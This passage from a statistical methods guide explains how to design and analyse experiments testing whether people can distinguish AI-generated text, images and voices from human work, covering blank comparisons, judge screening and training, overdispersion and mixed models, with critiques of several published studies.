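Two batches of human work can also differ from each other. Suppose the travel website takes its human reviews from one booking site, and judges can tell them from AI reviews 58% of the time. That booking site may ask its guests particular questions or attract a particular kind of traveler. Judges might be just as good at telling its reviews from another booking site's, and the 58% would then be little evidence of a difference between AI and human reviews in general.

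A blank comparison, in which both items are human, shows whether this is happening. Xu and colleagues included one in their study, which used images from eight generators and two separate sets of real photographs and let participants declare a tie. Participants should have found the two sets of photographs equally realistic, and the researchers say that a strong preference for one would have pointed to unreliable or biased judging. Both sets ranked clearly above all eight generators.

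This blank was too small to rule out a modest bias. Ten sources make 45 pairings, so only about 107 of the 4,800 judgments would have compared the two sets of photographs. Xu and colleagues give counts for two pairings of generators, in which 43% and 46% of the answers were ties. If ties were about as common between the sets of photographs, about 60 judgments would have favored one set, with a margin of error of about 13 points. For a strict claim, the blank needs roughly as many judgments as the main comparison, spread over as many items.

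Both sets of photographs came from ImageNet, a standard image collection, so comparing them mainly checks the procedure. Comparing two distinct human sources, such as two booking sites, also shows how much human sources ordinarily differ. If the researcher runs the blank before the main test, the result can help in choosing the margin, as the comparison of guest and staff reviews did.

In a 2-AFC test, the researcher can mix the blank pairs with the others, tell judges that some pairs contain no AI item and ask them to choose anyway. Suppose judges pick the AI review in 58% of the pairs that set one against a human review from the first booking site. If they choose each site's reviews about equally often in the blank pairs, they are probably recognizing something about the AI reviews. If they choose the second site's review in 58% of the blank pairs, the AI reviews stand out from the first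 site's reviews no more than the second site's human reviews do.

### One model, one platform, one year

News outlets summarized the PNAS result in opposite ways. SMC España's headline says that people can barely tell AI political posts from human ones. Agencia SINC's *¿Los ciudadanos distinguen el contenido político generado con IA en redes sociales?* says that many people do identify such content, though only to a modest degree. Even if each of the 1,122 participants had judged only one pair, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 56% to 61%, so the posts would fail a similarity test with a margin of 55%. Agencia SINC's summary is therefore closer to the evidence.

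The average also hides differences between platforms and models. Participants did better with posts from TikTok and worse with posts from X, and Gayo Avello notes that their performance also varied with the model that generated the posts. The same participants would have had a different average with a different mix of platforms or models. With a strict margin, posts from X might pass while posts from TikTok fail, so the researcher should report a score and confidence interval for each platform and model.

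Results for images have changed quickly. Among US adults, the score Das reports fell from about 71% for early Midjourney models to 54% for models released since 2025. If these are detection rates, and people judged images from both groups of models alongside the same photographs, then d′ fell by about 0.45, whatever the false alarm rate was. But whether 54% is close to chance depends on the false alarm rate. If people also called 46% of the photographs AI, d′ for the recent models is 0.2, which almost anyone would call indistinguishable. If they called only 30% of the photographs AI, d′ is 0.6.

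An undated claim about "AI images" could mean either 71% or 54%. The title or abstract should name the model and the year, and the setting if the result depends on it, such as "posts on X by a given model, tested in November 2026". Researchers who keep the same human items, prompts and instructions can repeat the test with each new model and see how the score changes. They should include some of the old AI items each time, because people also learn what AI output looks like, and the score could stay the same while both the models and the judges improve.

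## Choosing and screening the judges

*Sensory analysis* (2023), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for recruiting and training tasters, describes a panel as a "measuring instrument" and points out that the results depend on its members. The same is true of tests of AI output, so the researcher has to decide who the judges should be before recruiting anyone, and sometimes has to test the candidates too.

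### From volunteer to expert

ISO distinguishes four kinds of assessor, its word for a judge. Naive assessors meet no particular criterion. Screened assessors have passed tests of their senses, and trained assessors have learned one or more test methods. Expert assessors have proven sensitivity and long experience, and they judge many products consistently.

According to ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2022), a draft of the standard, a laboratory first recruits naive candidates, screens them, trains those who pass, and checks that the training worked. It may then train some further as experts. The screening covers color vision, hearing, taste, smell, touch and the ability to describe what one perceives. Laboratories consider candidates' potential rather than their current performance, according to ANSI's *ISO 8586:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute. After training, the laboratory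 regularly checks that its assessors still meet the criteria it used to choose them.

The right choice of judges depends on the question. A soda company should test a new sweetener on its most sensitive tasters to find out whether it changes the taste at all, and on customers to find out whether they will notice.

A researcher can show that AI hotel reviews differ perceptibly from human ones with just one judge who reliably tells them apart, even if that judge is unusual. The ideal panel for this is a few able people who each judge hundreds of reviews. Finding out whether a travel website's readers would notice the difference requires a sample of those readers, preferably hundreds of people who each judge a few reviews.

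Even mild screening changes whom a panel represents. Ivory and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 30 who reported no hearing loss for their study of AI faces and voices. That makes sense for studying perception, but their result for voices, 54% correct, doesn't show how well pensioners would recognize a cloned voice on the telephone. Taking part in a test also changes people, and ISO has a separate word, "initiated", for someone who has already been in a sensory test. A panel that represents the public should therefore consist of people new to the task.

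### Five readers and 300 articles

The choice of judges made a large difference in Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). The researchers hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A language model wrote each of the others to match a published article's title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers labeled every article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They got no feedback on their answers.

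Five readers with varied backgrounds first judged a batch of 60 articles. One of them, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The other four did not use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and did little better than guessing. The researchers then recruited four more people who often used language models for writing, and all four did about as well as the daily editor.

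| Readers | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | Average confidence | d′ (from the averages) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four without experience of writing with AI | 57% | 52% | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Five with experience | 93% | 3% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The experienced readers reached a d′ of 3.3, which corresponds to 99% correct answers in 2-AFC. If the study had used only the four inexperienced readers, it would have produced 240 judgments of the same articles, barely more than half of them correct, and the researchers could have reported that people cannot tell AI articles from human ones.

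The inexperienced readers had wrong theories about AI writing. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI. The experienced readers knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial".

The five experienced readers then judged four more batches of 60 articles. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each reader $45 for a list of the clues they used and compiled the lists into a guide. They then told OpenAI's o1-pro model to write articles that would get past someone following the guide, which the researchers call humanizing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each batch and the number of articles that a majority of the five got wrong.

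| AI articles in the batch | Average reader | Weakest reader overall | Errors by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 97% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 88% | 58% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 83% | 48% | 0 of 60 |

The majority vote misclassified one of 300 articles and got every humanized article right. But a vote of five is more accurate than any one reader. The individual readers averaged 91% over the five batches, and a claim about a single careful reader should use that figure. Voting helped because the readers noticed different things. For example, only one had spotted the recurring names, although well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

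Skill at spotting AI text can go out of date quickly. The weakest reader got at least 90% right in each of the first three batches, then recognized only five of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones. The new model used more contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a human author. The other four readers still averaged 92% on the humanized batch, although the group became less confident.

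These results come from very few people. If experience made no difference, all four recruits would outscore all four inexperienced readers only about once in 70 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear which part of the recruits' background matters. People who use AI for editing or copywriting may simply be good editors who might have spotted AI articles without ever having used a language model.

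The articles were also all professionally edited American non-fiction or imitations of it, and the models date from 2024. The study shows that readers could tell those models' articles from human ones, but not that the same five people could do so with a model from late 2026 or one fine-tuned on a particular author.

### Who makes a good judge?

People's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how well they will judge. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. How often participants used AI did not significantly predict how well they did.

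This is compatible with the results for the five experienced readers. People can use AI every day to plan meals or look things up without paying attention to its prose. The Czech texts were also about 100 words long, so even an experienced editor would have had little text to judge from. Someone recruiting judges should therefore ask what candidates use AI for, and treat the answer as a reason to test them rather than proof of skill.

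Confidence is no better a guide to accuracy. Half of the Czech participants were not told whether their answers were right, and the answers this group was most certain of were wrong more than half of the time.

For faces, the obvious candidates are super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Dunn, White and colleagues compared 36 of them with 89 motivated controls in *Too good to be true*. Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026) reports that each person judged 200 faces, half of them AI-generated, and the super-recognizers got 57.3% right and the controls 50.7%. The super-recognizers tended to call a face AI if it looked too average, while the controls often took older-looking faces to be real.

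The difference of about seven points is modest, and UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) notes that some controls did better than some super-recognizers. The study's abstract also says that super-recognizers outperformed a typical sample by 15%. If this means percentage points, typical people got only about 42% right, and the motivated controls, who were also above average at recognizing faces, beat them by about eight points. The choice of control group would then have mattered at least as much as exceptional face recognition.

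Combining the answers of eight super-recognizers significantly improved accuracy, but combining the controls' answers did not help. Voting amplifies the average judge's advantage over chance, and the controls, who averaged 50.7%, were barely more accurate than chance.

In two studies with 250 people each, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) found that people who are good at telling similar objects apart are also better at telling AI faces from real ones (*Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*). This skill predicted performance better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. It is still a weak screening tool, because its correlation with the scores was only about 0.2. The tenth of participants with the best object recognition got 67% right, against 56% for the lowest tenth.

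Skill in judging one medium does not seem to carry over to another. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, skill at judging faces explained only 2% of the variation in skill at judging voices. Candidates for a panel on cloned voices should therefore take a screening test that uses voices.

### Testing the candidates

The most direct way to find out which candidates can tell AI output from human work is to test them. Chow and colleagues developed the AI Face Test to compare how well people do this with faces. The test shows 75 pairs of faces for about 1.5 seconds each. One face in each pair is real and the other was made by the image generator StyleGAN, and participants then click on the side where the real face was. When 100 people retook the test a week later, their first and second scores correlated at 0.70.

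That is high enough to show stable differences between people, but it still calls for caution. Someone who scores 20 points above average the first time can expect to score about 14 points above average the second time, because a high score usually includes some luck.

Chow and colleagues used an older generator because almost everyone might score near the guessing rate on the newest faces, and the test then couldn't identify the best judges. They chose pairs that varied in difficulty and that people who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to get right. They used forced choice so that scores wouldn't depend on how readily someone calls a face AI-generated. They gave no feedback during the test itself because they wanted to measure ability rather than learning.

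To screen judges of AI hotel reviews, the researcher could start by testing candidates on 40 pairs of one human review and one from an older model whose reviews earlier panels could recognize. Candidates who fail on these pairs are poor judges, whereas failing on the newest model's reviews might just mean the reviews are good.

The researcher should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. Guessing gives 20 correct answers out of 40 on average, and a guesser reaches 26 or more about 4% of the time. With a pass mark of 26, if 200 people apply and none of them can tell the reviews apart, about eight will still pass. These eight will have averaged 67% on the screening test by luck and would average 50% on new reviews, so the researcher should not report the 67% as the accuracy of an "expert panel".

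A second round with 40 new pairs, perhaps a week later, removes nearly all of the lucky guessers.

| Candidate's true accuracy | Passes one round (26 of 40) | Passes both rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 65% | 57% | 33% |
| 75% | 95% | 89% |

Two rounds also reject most candidates with moderate ability. That is acceptable if the aim is to find the best judges. Longer rounds would make the screening more precise.

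The real test then needs new reviews, and only the answers about those count towards the result. For instance, the translators who sorted Farrell's three stories correctly would have to do the same with other stories before anyone could call them experts.

People who score far below the guessing rate are also worth considering as judges. A candidate with 14 or fewer correct answers out of 40 is as unlikely to be guessing as one with 26 or more, and probably has the labels reversed. Some people correct this by themselves. In Gauthier's second study, participants with better object recognition learned more quickly which faces were real, even without feedback. To find out whether any perceptible difference exists, a researcher who follows the laboratories' practice of selecting for potential would keep these candidates and show them labeled examples.

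Screening for ability is different from checking attention. Anyone who is paying attention should be able to pass an attention check. Chow and colleagues included cartoon faces as a check, and Milička and colleagues asked what the last two texts had been about and excluded 33 of 291 people for wrong answers. Even skilled volunteers can fail such checks. In their first experiment, Gray and colleagues excluded 27 of 90 super-recognizers for failing a check that required them to withhold their answer whenever an object such as a chair or a lamp appeared. A study of the general public can exclude inattentive people, but not people who are bad at recognizing AI, since they are part of the public.

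Passing a screening test doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well with newer models. The weakest of the five experienced readers would have passed any reasonable screening with GPT-4o or Claude and then failed completely with o1-pro. Mixing some of the older, recognizable reviews into the real test provides a positive control. If judges still recognize those but not the new ones, they have kept their skill and the new reviews are harder to recognize. The panel may also need retraining when a new model comes out.

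### What training does to a panel

Training can turn moderate judges into good ones, but a little training can make AI output look indistinguishable when it isn't. Gray and colleagues asked participants to pick the AI face from pairs. Some first received the five minutes of instruction and practice described earlier, while others had no training.

| Participants | Correct without training | Correct with training |
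| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruited online from the public | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers | 54% | 64% |

The untrained public scored 42%, the worse-than-guessing result described earlier. Ordinary participants who had been trained scored 48%, which was not significantly different from guessing. The 90% interval is roughly 45% to 51%, which would come very close to passing even a similarity test with margins on both sides. A researcher who had tested only this group could have concluded that these faces were indistinguishable from photographs, but the results for the untrained public and the trained super-recognizers both show that they were not.

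This can happen whenever judges start out with the wrong labels, because their average passes through 50% as they improve. The panels in Dunn and colleagues' study fit the same pattern, with typical people at about 42%, motivated controls at 51% and super-recognizers at 57%. Only the controls look as if they were guessing. Researchers who train their judges should therefore continue until scores on practice items level off, and report each judge's results.

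Super-recognizers gained about as much from the training as other people. Since the training mostly covered visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, Gray and colleagues think super-recognizers had been relying on something else. For the same reason, the training will probably lose its value when a new generator stops producing these flaws.

Feedback can improve judges' accuracy even without any explanation of what to look for. Each of the Czech participants judged 17 pairs of texts, not counting attention checks. Those who learned the right answer after every pair got 65.1% right (d′ of about 0.55), and the others got 55.4% (d′ of about 0.19). The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, including the answers people gave before they had learned anything. The regression by Milička and colleagues implies that accuracy rose from roughly 53% at the beginning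 to 75% at the end, although the actual scores went up and down a lot.

The feedback seems to have corrected false beliefs. Participants without it tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when that was true, compared with about three times as high for participants with feedback. Some participants without feedback were wrong almost every time, apparently because they stuck to a bad strategy, and nobody in the feedback group did this.

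Giving judges feedback before the real test takes little effort and works well if the panel is supposed to find any perceptible difference. The study of intelligence analysts also suggests that a short session can raise d′. Feedback during the test is a mistake when the panel represents the public, because after a dozen pairs the judges would know more about AI writing than the people they represent.

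### Chicken farmers and fraud victims

Some people argue that only knowledgeable and diligent judges make a fair test. Lucullus makes an early version of this argument in Cicero's dialogue *On Academic Scepticism*, where he defends the senses by pointing to chicken farmers who have learned to see differences between eggs that look identical to everyone else.

If all AI companies stopped changing their models today, people would keep reading the models' output and gradually learn its habits. Their scores in detection tests would rise even though the output stayed the same. If inexperienced judges had called the output indistinguishable at the start, their verdict would have reflected their own inexperience. The nine freelancers' results support this view, since four of them did hardly better than guessing on articles that the other five found easy.

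Cicero replied to the example of the farmers that if people need a rare skill to see a difference, that is hardly a point in favor of the senses. The modern version of his reply is that fraud targets ordinary people. A criminal with a fake profile picture only has to fool the person who receives the message, even if a trained super-recognizer would have been suspicious. A test with expert judges would therefore make the picture seem less dangerous than it is.

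Even a test with ordinary judges may overstate how well people detect AI output in everyday life. Ivory and colleagues point out that participants in such studies know that some of the items are synthetic. Outside a study, people tend to assume that what they see is genuine unless something makes them suspicious, so they may detect considerably less.

Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. A panel of diligent judges tests whether people can perceive a difference, while a panel of ordinary judges tests whether the people likely to encounter AI output would notice it. People get confused when they use one panel to answer the other question.

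| Result | Is there a perceptible difference? | Would the public notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened experts can tell | Yes | Unknown |
| Screened experts pass a strict similarity test | Probably not, for people with their skill and training | Probably not |
| A sample of the public can tell | Yes | Yes, at least when asked to look |
| A sample of the public passes a strict similarity test | Unknown | Most people would not |

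The result in the second row is the hardest to obtain and the most informative, but it applies only to the experts in the test. A critic can always ask for judges with more practice, more time or better tools, and the argument for diligent judges sets no limit on such requests. Researchers who claim that experts cannot tell AI output from human work should therefore report how they found the experts, what screening the experts had to pass, how much training they had and how long they could look at each item.

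The public also includes some experts, and whether they matter depends on how people encounter the AI output. Suppose that 5% of a magazine's readers are as good as the five experienced freelancers and get 91% right, while the rest get 52%. The average is then 54%, which is close to guessing. A fraudster who writes to one reader at a time will reach an inexperienced one 95% of the time and so faces little risk. An editor who prints an AI-written article for everyone faces more, because any 100 readers will almost certainly include at least one who can probably recognize it and tell the others.

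## Analysing repeated judgments and differences between judges

If each judge answers many questions, individual scores can show whether a few judges can recognize AI output, which the panel's average does not show. But treating repeated answers from the same judge as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

### A hundred judgments from ten people

Suppose the travel website shows ten people the same five pairs of reviews, twice each, and asks which review in each pair is the AI's. That makes 100 judgments. If they were independent, like 100 coin tosses, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

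These judgments are not independent. A judge who believes that machines never misspell a word will apply that belief to all ten answers. And if the AI's review in one pair praises the beach in a city without a coast, nearly everyone will get that pair right. An approximate formula takes both problems into account:

```
SE² ≈ [ p(1 − p) / N ] × [ 1 + (m − 1) ρJ + (r − 1) ρI ]
```

Here p is the average score, N is the number of judgments, m is the number from each judge and r is the number about each pair. ρJ is the correlation between judgments from the same judge, and ρI is the correlation between judgments about the same pair. If both correlations are 0.1, the second bracket is 3.8. The 100 judgments then give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the margin of error is 19 points.

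Even a correlation of 0.1 means that true success rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The AI images in *Characterizing Photorealism* varied about that much. Asking the same ten people more questions has limited benefit. If each of them judged the same 100 pairs once, the website would have 1,000 judgments, which together would be about as informative as 85 independent ones.

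Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The software company SAS gives the example of birth defect studies, where animals from the same litter tend to respond alike. Researchers who count each animal as independent therefore overstate the precision of their results. In taste tests, overdispersion can come from mixing more and less sensitive judges. In *Sensory Difference Tests: Overdispersion and Warm-Up*, neither a group of less sensitive judges nor a group of more sensitive ones showed overdispersion in forced-choice tests, but the two groups combined did. After a warm-up made the less sensitive judges more sensitive, the combined group no longer showed it.

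### Two panels that average 55%

Imagine two panels of 100 judges, with each judge assessing 20 pairs of reviews. In the even panel, every judge has a 55% chance of picking the AI review. In the mixed panel, ten judges pick it 95% of the time and the other 90 pick it just over half the time. Both panels average 55%, or about 1,100 correct answers out of 2,000, so an analysis of the total alone can't distinguish them.

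The individual scores differ:

| Correct answers out of 20 | Judges in the even panel | Judges in the mixed panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–8 | 13 | 21 |
| 9–12 | 62 | 56 |
| 13–16 | 25 | 13 |
| 17–20 | 0 or 1 | 10 |

If all judges have the same success rate p and each answers n questions, the variance of their scores should be about np(1 − p), which is 4.95 here. The even panel's variance is close to this, but the mixed panel's is 11.7, or 2.4 times the expected value. With 100 judges who all had the same success rate, a ratio above 1.25 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

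This difference shows only when each judge assesses many pairs. With only five pairs each, about five judges in the even panel and 11 in the mixed panel would get a perfect score, and many of those 11 would not be real experts. With one pair each, the two panels would look exactly alike, however many judges took part.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the result, because ten members of the mixed panel could reliably identify an AI review and no member of the even panel could. In *On the number of perceivers in a triangle test with replications*, Meyners notes that the main question is often how many consumers would perceive a difference, and proposes a model for estimating that number without assuming that each person always or never perceives the difference.

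### Models for judges and items

The beta-binomial model gives each judge a personal success rate, drawn from a flexible curve between 0 and 1 called a beta distribution. It estimates the average rate, μ, and the overdispersion, γ, which determine the variance of the scores:

```
variance of scores = n μ(1 − μ) [ 1 + (n − 1) γ ]
```

γ is 0 if all judges have the same success rate and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong. For the mixed panel, γ is about 0.07. The model captures how widely the judges differ but can miss the shape of the differences. A beta distribution with the mixed panel's average and γ has a single hump, and predicts that five judges will get 17 or more pairs right when ten actually do. Researchers should therefore plot the individual scores as well as fit the model.

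The chance-corrected beta-binomial model applies the same curve to the part of each judge's success rate that lies above guessing:

```
judge's success rate = pg + (1 − pg) × D,   with D drawn from a beta distribution
```

This model estimates the average of D and how much D varies between judges. *Analyzing data using the chance-corrected beta-binomial model* (2019) emphasizes that both estimates are uncertain and gives confidence intervals for them. Because D cannot be negative, the model assumes that no judge does worse than guessing. That is often reasonable in food tests, but judges of AI output sometimes can tell it from human work and label the two the wrong way round, so the ordinary beta-binomial is safer for 2-AFC.

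Linander (2018), *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, a doctoral thesis from DTU, gives an example where pooling the answers obscures large differences between judges. Fifteen judges each took 12 tests, which the example treats as tetrad tests. They answered 70 of the 180 correctly, or 39%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The plain binomial test gives a p-value of 0.07. But two of the judges got 10 and 11 right, while the other 13 averaged 31%, slightly below the guessing rate. If all 15 were guessing, two scores of 10 or more would occur in only about three in 100,000 panels. The chance-corrected model, which takes the differences between judges into account, gives a p-value of 0.0004.

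Neither beta-binomial model accounts for items. Food scientists can often manage without an item effect because samples from one recipe are nearly the same, but with texts or images a researcher usually needs a mixed model, which includes effects for both judges and items:

```
2-AFC           P(correct) = Φ( μ + judge + pair )
single item     P("AI")    = Φ( −c + d′ × s + item )      s = ½ for AI items, −½ for human items
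```

In the 2-AFC model, the judge and pair effects vary around zero, and √2 × μ is the d′ of a typical judge with a typical pair. In the single-item model, each judge has their own criterion, c, and sensitivity, d′. The model estimates the average of each and how much judges and items vary. Linander develops models of this kind for paired comparisons, with an effect for each judge and results in units of d′.

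A mixed model often gives a higher d′ than the pooled percentage suggests. If a typical judge has a d′ of 1 on typical pairs, that judge gets 76% of them right. But if the judge and pair effects each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the panel averages only 72%, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% even for very good judges or very easy pairs.

| Analysis | What it estimates | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
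| Plain binomial | Average accuracy | Every judgment comes from a new judge and concerns a new item |
| Beta-binomial | Average accuracy and the spread between judges | Judges answer many questions, each about different items |
| Chance-corrected beta-binomial | The same, if nobody does worse than guessing | Triangle and tetrad tests with many questions per judge |
| Mixed model | Average d′, the spread between judges and the spread between items | Several judges see the same items |

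### When the plain binomial test still works

Sensory scientists have disagreed about whether the plain binomial test is valid when judges answer more than once. Lee and O'Mahony (2006), in *Sensory Difference Testing*, warn that pooling repeated judgments from several people can produce many false positives, and recommend beta-binomial analysis. Kunert and Meyners (1999), in *On the triangle test with replication*, had argued that the plain test is valid if the null hypothesis is that the products are the same and the researcher randomizes the samples properly. Under those conditions, no judge can be better than another at telling the products apart, so every answer is an independent guess with a one-in-three chance of being correct.

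Kunert and Meyners are right about that null hypothesis, but their argument needs care when applied to AI output because no two texts are the same. Suppose AI reviews are no duller than human ones overall, but the AI's review in one pair is very dull. If 50 judges see that pair, most may pick the dull review as the AI's, and the plain test would treat their answers as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

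The problem disappears if the researcher uses each pair only once. If the two sources are alike, no habit or theory can help a judge guess which review in a new pair is the AI's. A difference test with the plain binomial is therefore valid even if a few judges answer hundreds of questions, as long as no item appears twice. The test may still fail to detect a few able judges, as in Linander's example.

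Similarity tests need more caution because their null hypothesis is that judges perceive a difference. Some judges may then perceive it better than others, and Christensen warns that this could make the plain binomial test pass too easily. Suppose ten people judge 20 pairs each, the margin is 60%, and the judges' true average success rate is exactly 60%. The test should pass 5% of the time. If the judges' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it passes about 16% of the time.

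More advanced models don't fully solve this. Linander's thesis reports that the usual test based on the chance-corrected model, with 20 judges and two answers each, had a false positive rate of about 1% instead of the intended 5%, and that nobody had checked how accurate the model's confidence intervals were for different numbers of judges and answers. The handbook containing that chapter recommends against using repeated judgments for similarity tests. Researchers who can recruit hundreds of people online can follow this advice by asking each person about one new pair. Those who need repeated answers, for example to look for experts, can calculate one score per judge and base the confidence interval on how much those scores vary. This accounts for differences between judges, but not for the effect of several judges seeing the same items.

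### Eleven translators out of 68

Most of the professional translators in Farrell's study had a clear opinion about whether a story was human or machine-generated, but they disagreed with one another. They rated each of three Italian stories from 0 (human) to 10 (machine-generated). A 1954 story by Alberto Moravia averaged 4.8, and two by ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.2 and 5.6. Averages this close to the midpoint could also come from translators who were unsure, but 82% of the individual ratings were between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10.

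One of the 69 translators did not rate all three stories. Farrell counted the others as successful if they rated Moravia's story below 5 and both of ChatGPT's above 5, with a gap of at least four points. Eleven of the 68, or 16.2%, succeeded, and nine did the exact opposite.

The 11 successes need to be compared with the number expected by luck. The translators knew that any number of the stories, from none to all three, might be machine-generated. Farrell assumes that a guesser is equally likely to believe that none, one, two or three are human. A guesser then has a one in four chance of correctly deciding that exactly one is human and a one in three chance of picking the right one, or one in 12 overall. If every translator guessed, about six would succeed on average, and the chance of 11 or more succeeding would be only 2.45%.

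But this assumption implies that half of all guessers would attribute all three stories to the same kind of author, and only three translators did. Nearly everyone else seems to have expected a mixture. If guessers are equally likely to believe that one story is human or that two are, the chance of success is one in six, and about 11 would succeed by chance.

That figure is too high, because translators who were unsure about any of the stories could hardly meet Farrell's criterion. Farrell's tables list 37 uncertain ratings (4 to 6) but do not show whether they came from a few people or many. Depending on how those ratings were spread, luck would produce roughly five to eight successes, and the probability of 11 or more would range from about 1% to nearly 20%. The successes are therefore weaker evidence of skill than Farrell suggests. If all 11 translators had succeeded by luck, only one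 or two would succeed again with three new stories.

Farrell also points out that 20 translators labelled Moravia's story differently from the other two, whether correctly or not. About nine to 16 would have done so by chance. Some translators probably did notice a difference, but because the test included only one human story, the difference may have been between Moravia and ChatGPT rather than between people and AI. Some translators took his rare words as a sign of human creativity, while others took them for machine errors. Farrell had chosen the two ChatGPT stories that students most often mistook for human work in an earlier experiment, so other ChatGPT stories may be easier to recognize.

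### Two thousand choices, 21 writers

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work with the help of a chatbot. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which one a human had written. They made 1,999 choices in total. Since all the writers had the same chatbot, the experiment measures the effect of the warning. Despite the paper's title, it does not test whether people can tell AI text from human text.

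The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Treating every choice as independent, Tabach calculates a p-value of 0.00024.

However, the choices concern only 41 texts, each appearing in about 100 pairs. Some texts won about 30% of their comparisons and one won 76%. If all the texts had been equally convincing, their win rates would have had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The published figures suggest about 12 points for the warned writers' texts and 10 for the others. With that much variation between texts, the standard error of the 54.1% is about 3.4 points rather than 1.1, and the p-value rises to about 0.2. Even that p-value is probably too low, because two texts by the same writer tended to do about equally well.

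One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose this writer's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the average falls to 52.1%, and even the test that treats every choice as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07. The writer still belongs in the analysis, since a warning may well persuade someone to write without AI. But the average would not depend so heavily on one person if the 1,999 choices were independent.

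Tabach acknowledges that the p-value may be too low and plans a mixed model with effects for judges and documents. For now, Tabach argues that the result is credible because it holds for both sides of the debate and for most levels of confidence and reading times. But these comparisons all involve the same 21 writers, so if the warned group happened to include a few more people who write naturally, the result would look consistent however one divided the choices.

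A clustered analysis needs to know, for every choice, who judged and which two texts they saw, and who wrote each text. The model could be

```
P(judge picks the warned writer's text) = Φ( μ + judge + warned text − unwarned text )
```

where each text's effect has one part for its writer and one for the text itself, and μ is the effect of the warning. The writer's part is essential because Tabach assigned the warning to writers, not to texts or judges. More judges would hardly improve the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the experiment would need roughly 100 writers in each group.

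### Thirty studies without individual scores

Ramos makes the opposite choice and uses the number of judges as the sample size. This is equivalent to assuming that each judge is either right about everything or wrong about everything, so that a second answer from the same person adds no information. For small panels, it makes a result above chance almost impossible:

| Judges | Accuracy needed for the 95% interval to exclude 50% |
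| --- | --- |
| 2 | Impossible, even with a perfect score |
| 6 | 90% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 63 | 62% |
| 250 | 56% |

Seven of the 30 studies had between two and eight judges. In the review's analysis, two raters do not count as above chance even though they recognized AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Two poetry experts who both identified the AI's poem do not count either. The 63 university lecturers, who were right about 60% of the time, just miss the threshold for above chance. Chow and colleagues' participants averaged 61% and meet it because there were 250 of them.

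The review has 34 estimates because four studies reported results for two settings, such as conversations with and without a warning about chatbots. Eight of the 34 intervals lie entirely above 50%, one lies entirely below it, and 25 include it. If people were guessing in every study, we would expect about one interval above 50% and one below by chance. Finding eight above is therefore strong evidence that some panels could tell AI output from human work. These eight include the intervals from all three studies of voices and from a study in which 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of a text 66% of the time.

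The 25 intervals that include 50% do not show that those panels were guessing. Many also include accuracies of 70% or more. Ramos supports the general conclusion by counting the studies' own conclusions. Researchers doubted that people beat chance in 17 studies and found that they did in six. But many of those 17 conclusions rely on non-significant difference tests, so the count repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence that people were guessing.

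Some of the percentages, such as the 28% for machine translations and the 64% in a study of AI-generated landscapes and interiors, are detection rates, so they cannot be compared with 50%. The selection of studies adds uncertainty because the search covered one database and Ramos screened the first 1,200 of the 22,541 records found, in order of relevance.

The table in the review supports the narrower conclusion that average accuracy varied greatly between studies, that some panels clearly did better than guessing, and that most panels were too small to settle the question. It cannot show how many individual judges could tell AI output from human work, because most of the studies published only a pooled percentage and Ramos could not reconstruct the individual scores. An average of 55% could come from a panel whose judges were all about equally accurate, or from one in which some judges were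 much more accurate than others.

Authors can publish one row of data for each judgment, listing the item, its true source, the judge's answer and an anonymous code for the judge. A reviewer could then fit a mixed model to the combined data from all the studies and estimate how much judges differ, even if each study had only a handful of judges.

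## Software as the judge, and the best any judge could do

The claim that people cannot tell AI output from human work is much weaker than the claim that nothing can. For example, the five experienced freelancers easily classified the articles that baffled the four inexperienced ones.

Software may also find differences that no reader would notice. If a chatbot ended every hotel review with two spaces, a one-line program could pick out its reviews every time, but people reading the reviews wouldn't see the spaces.

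### The best possible judge

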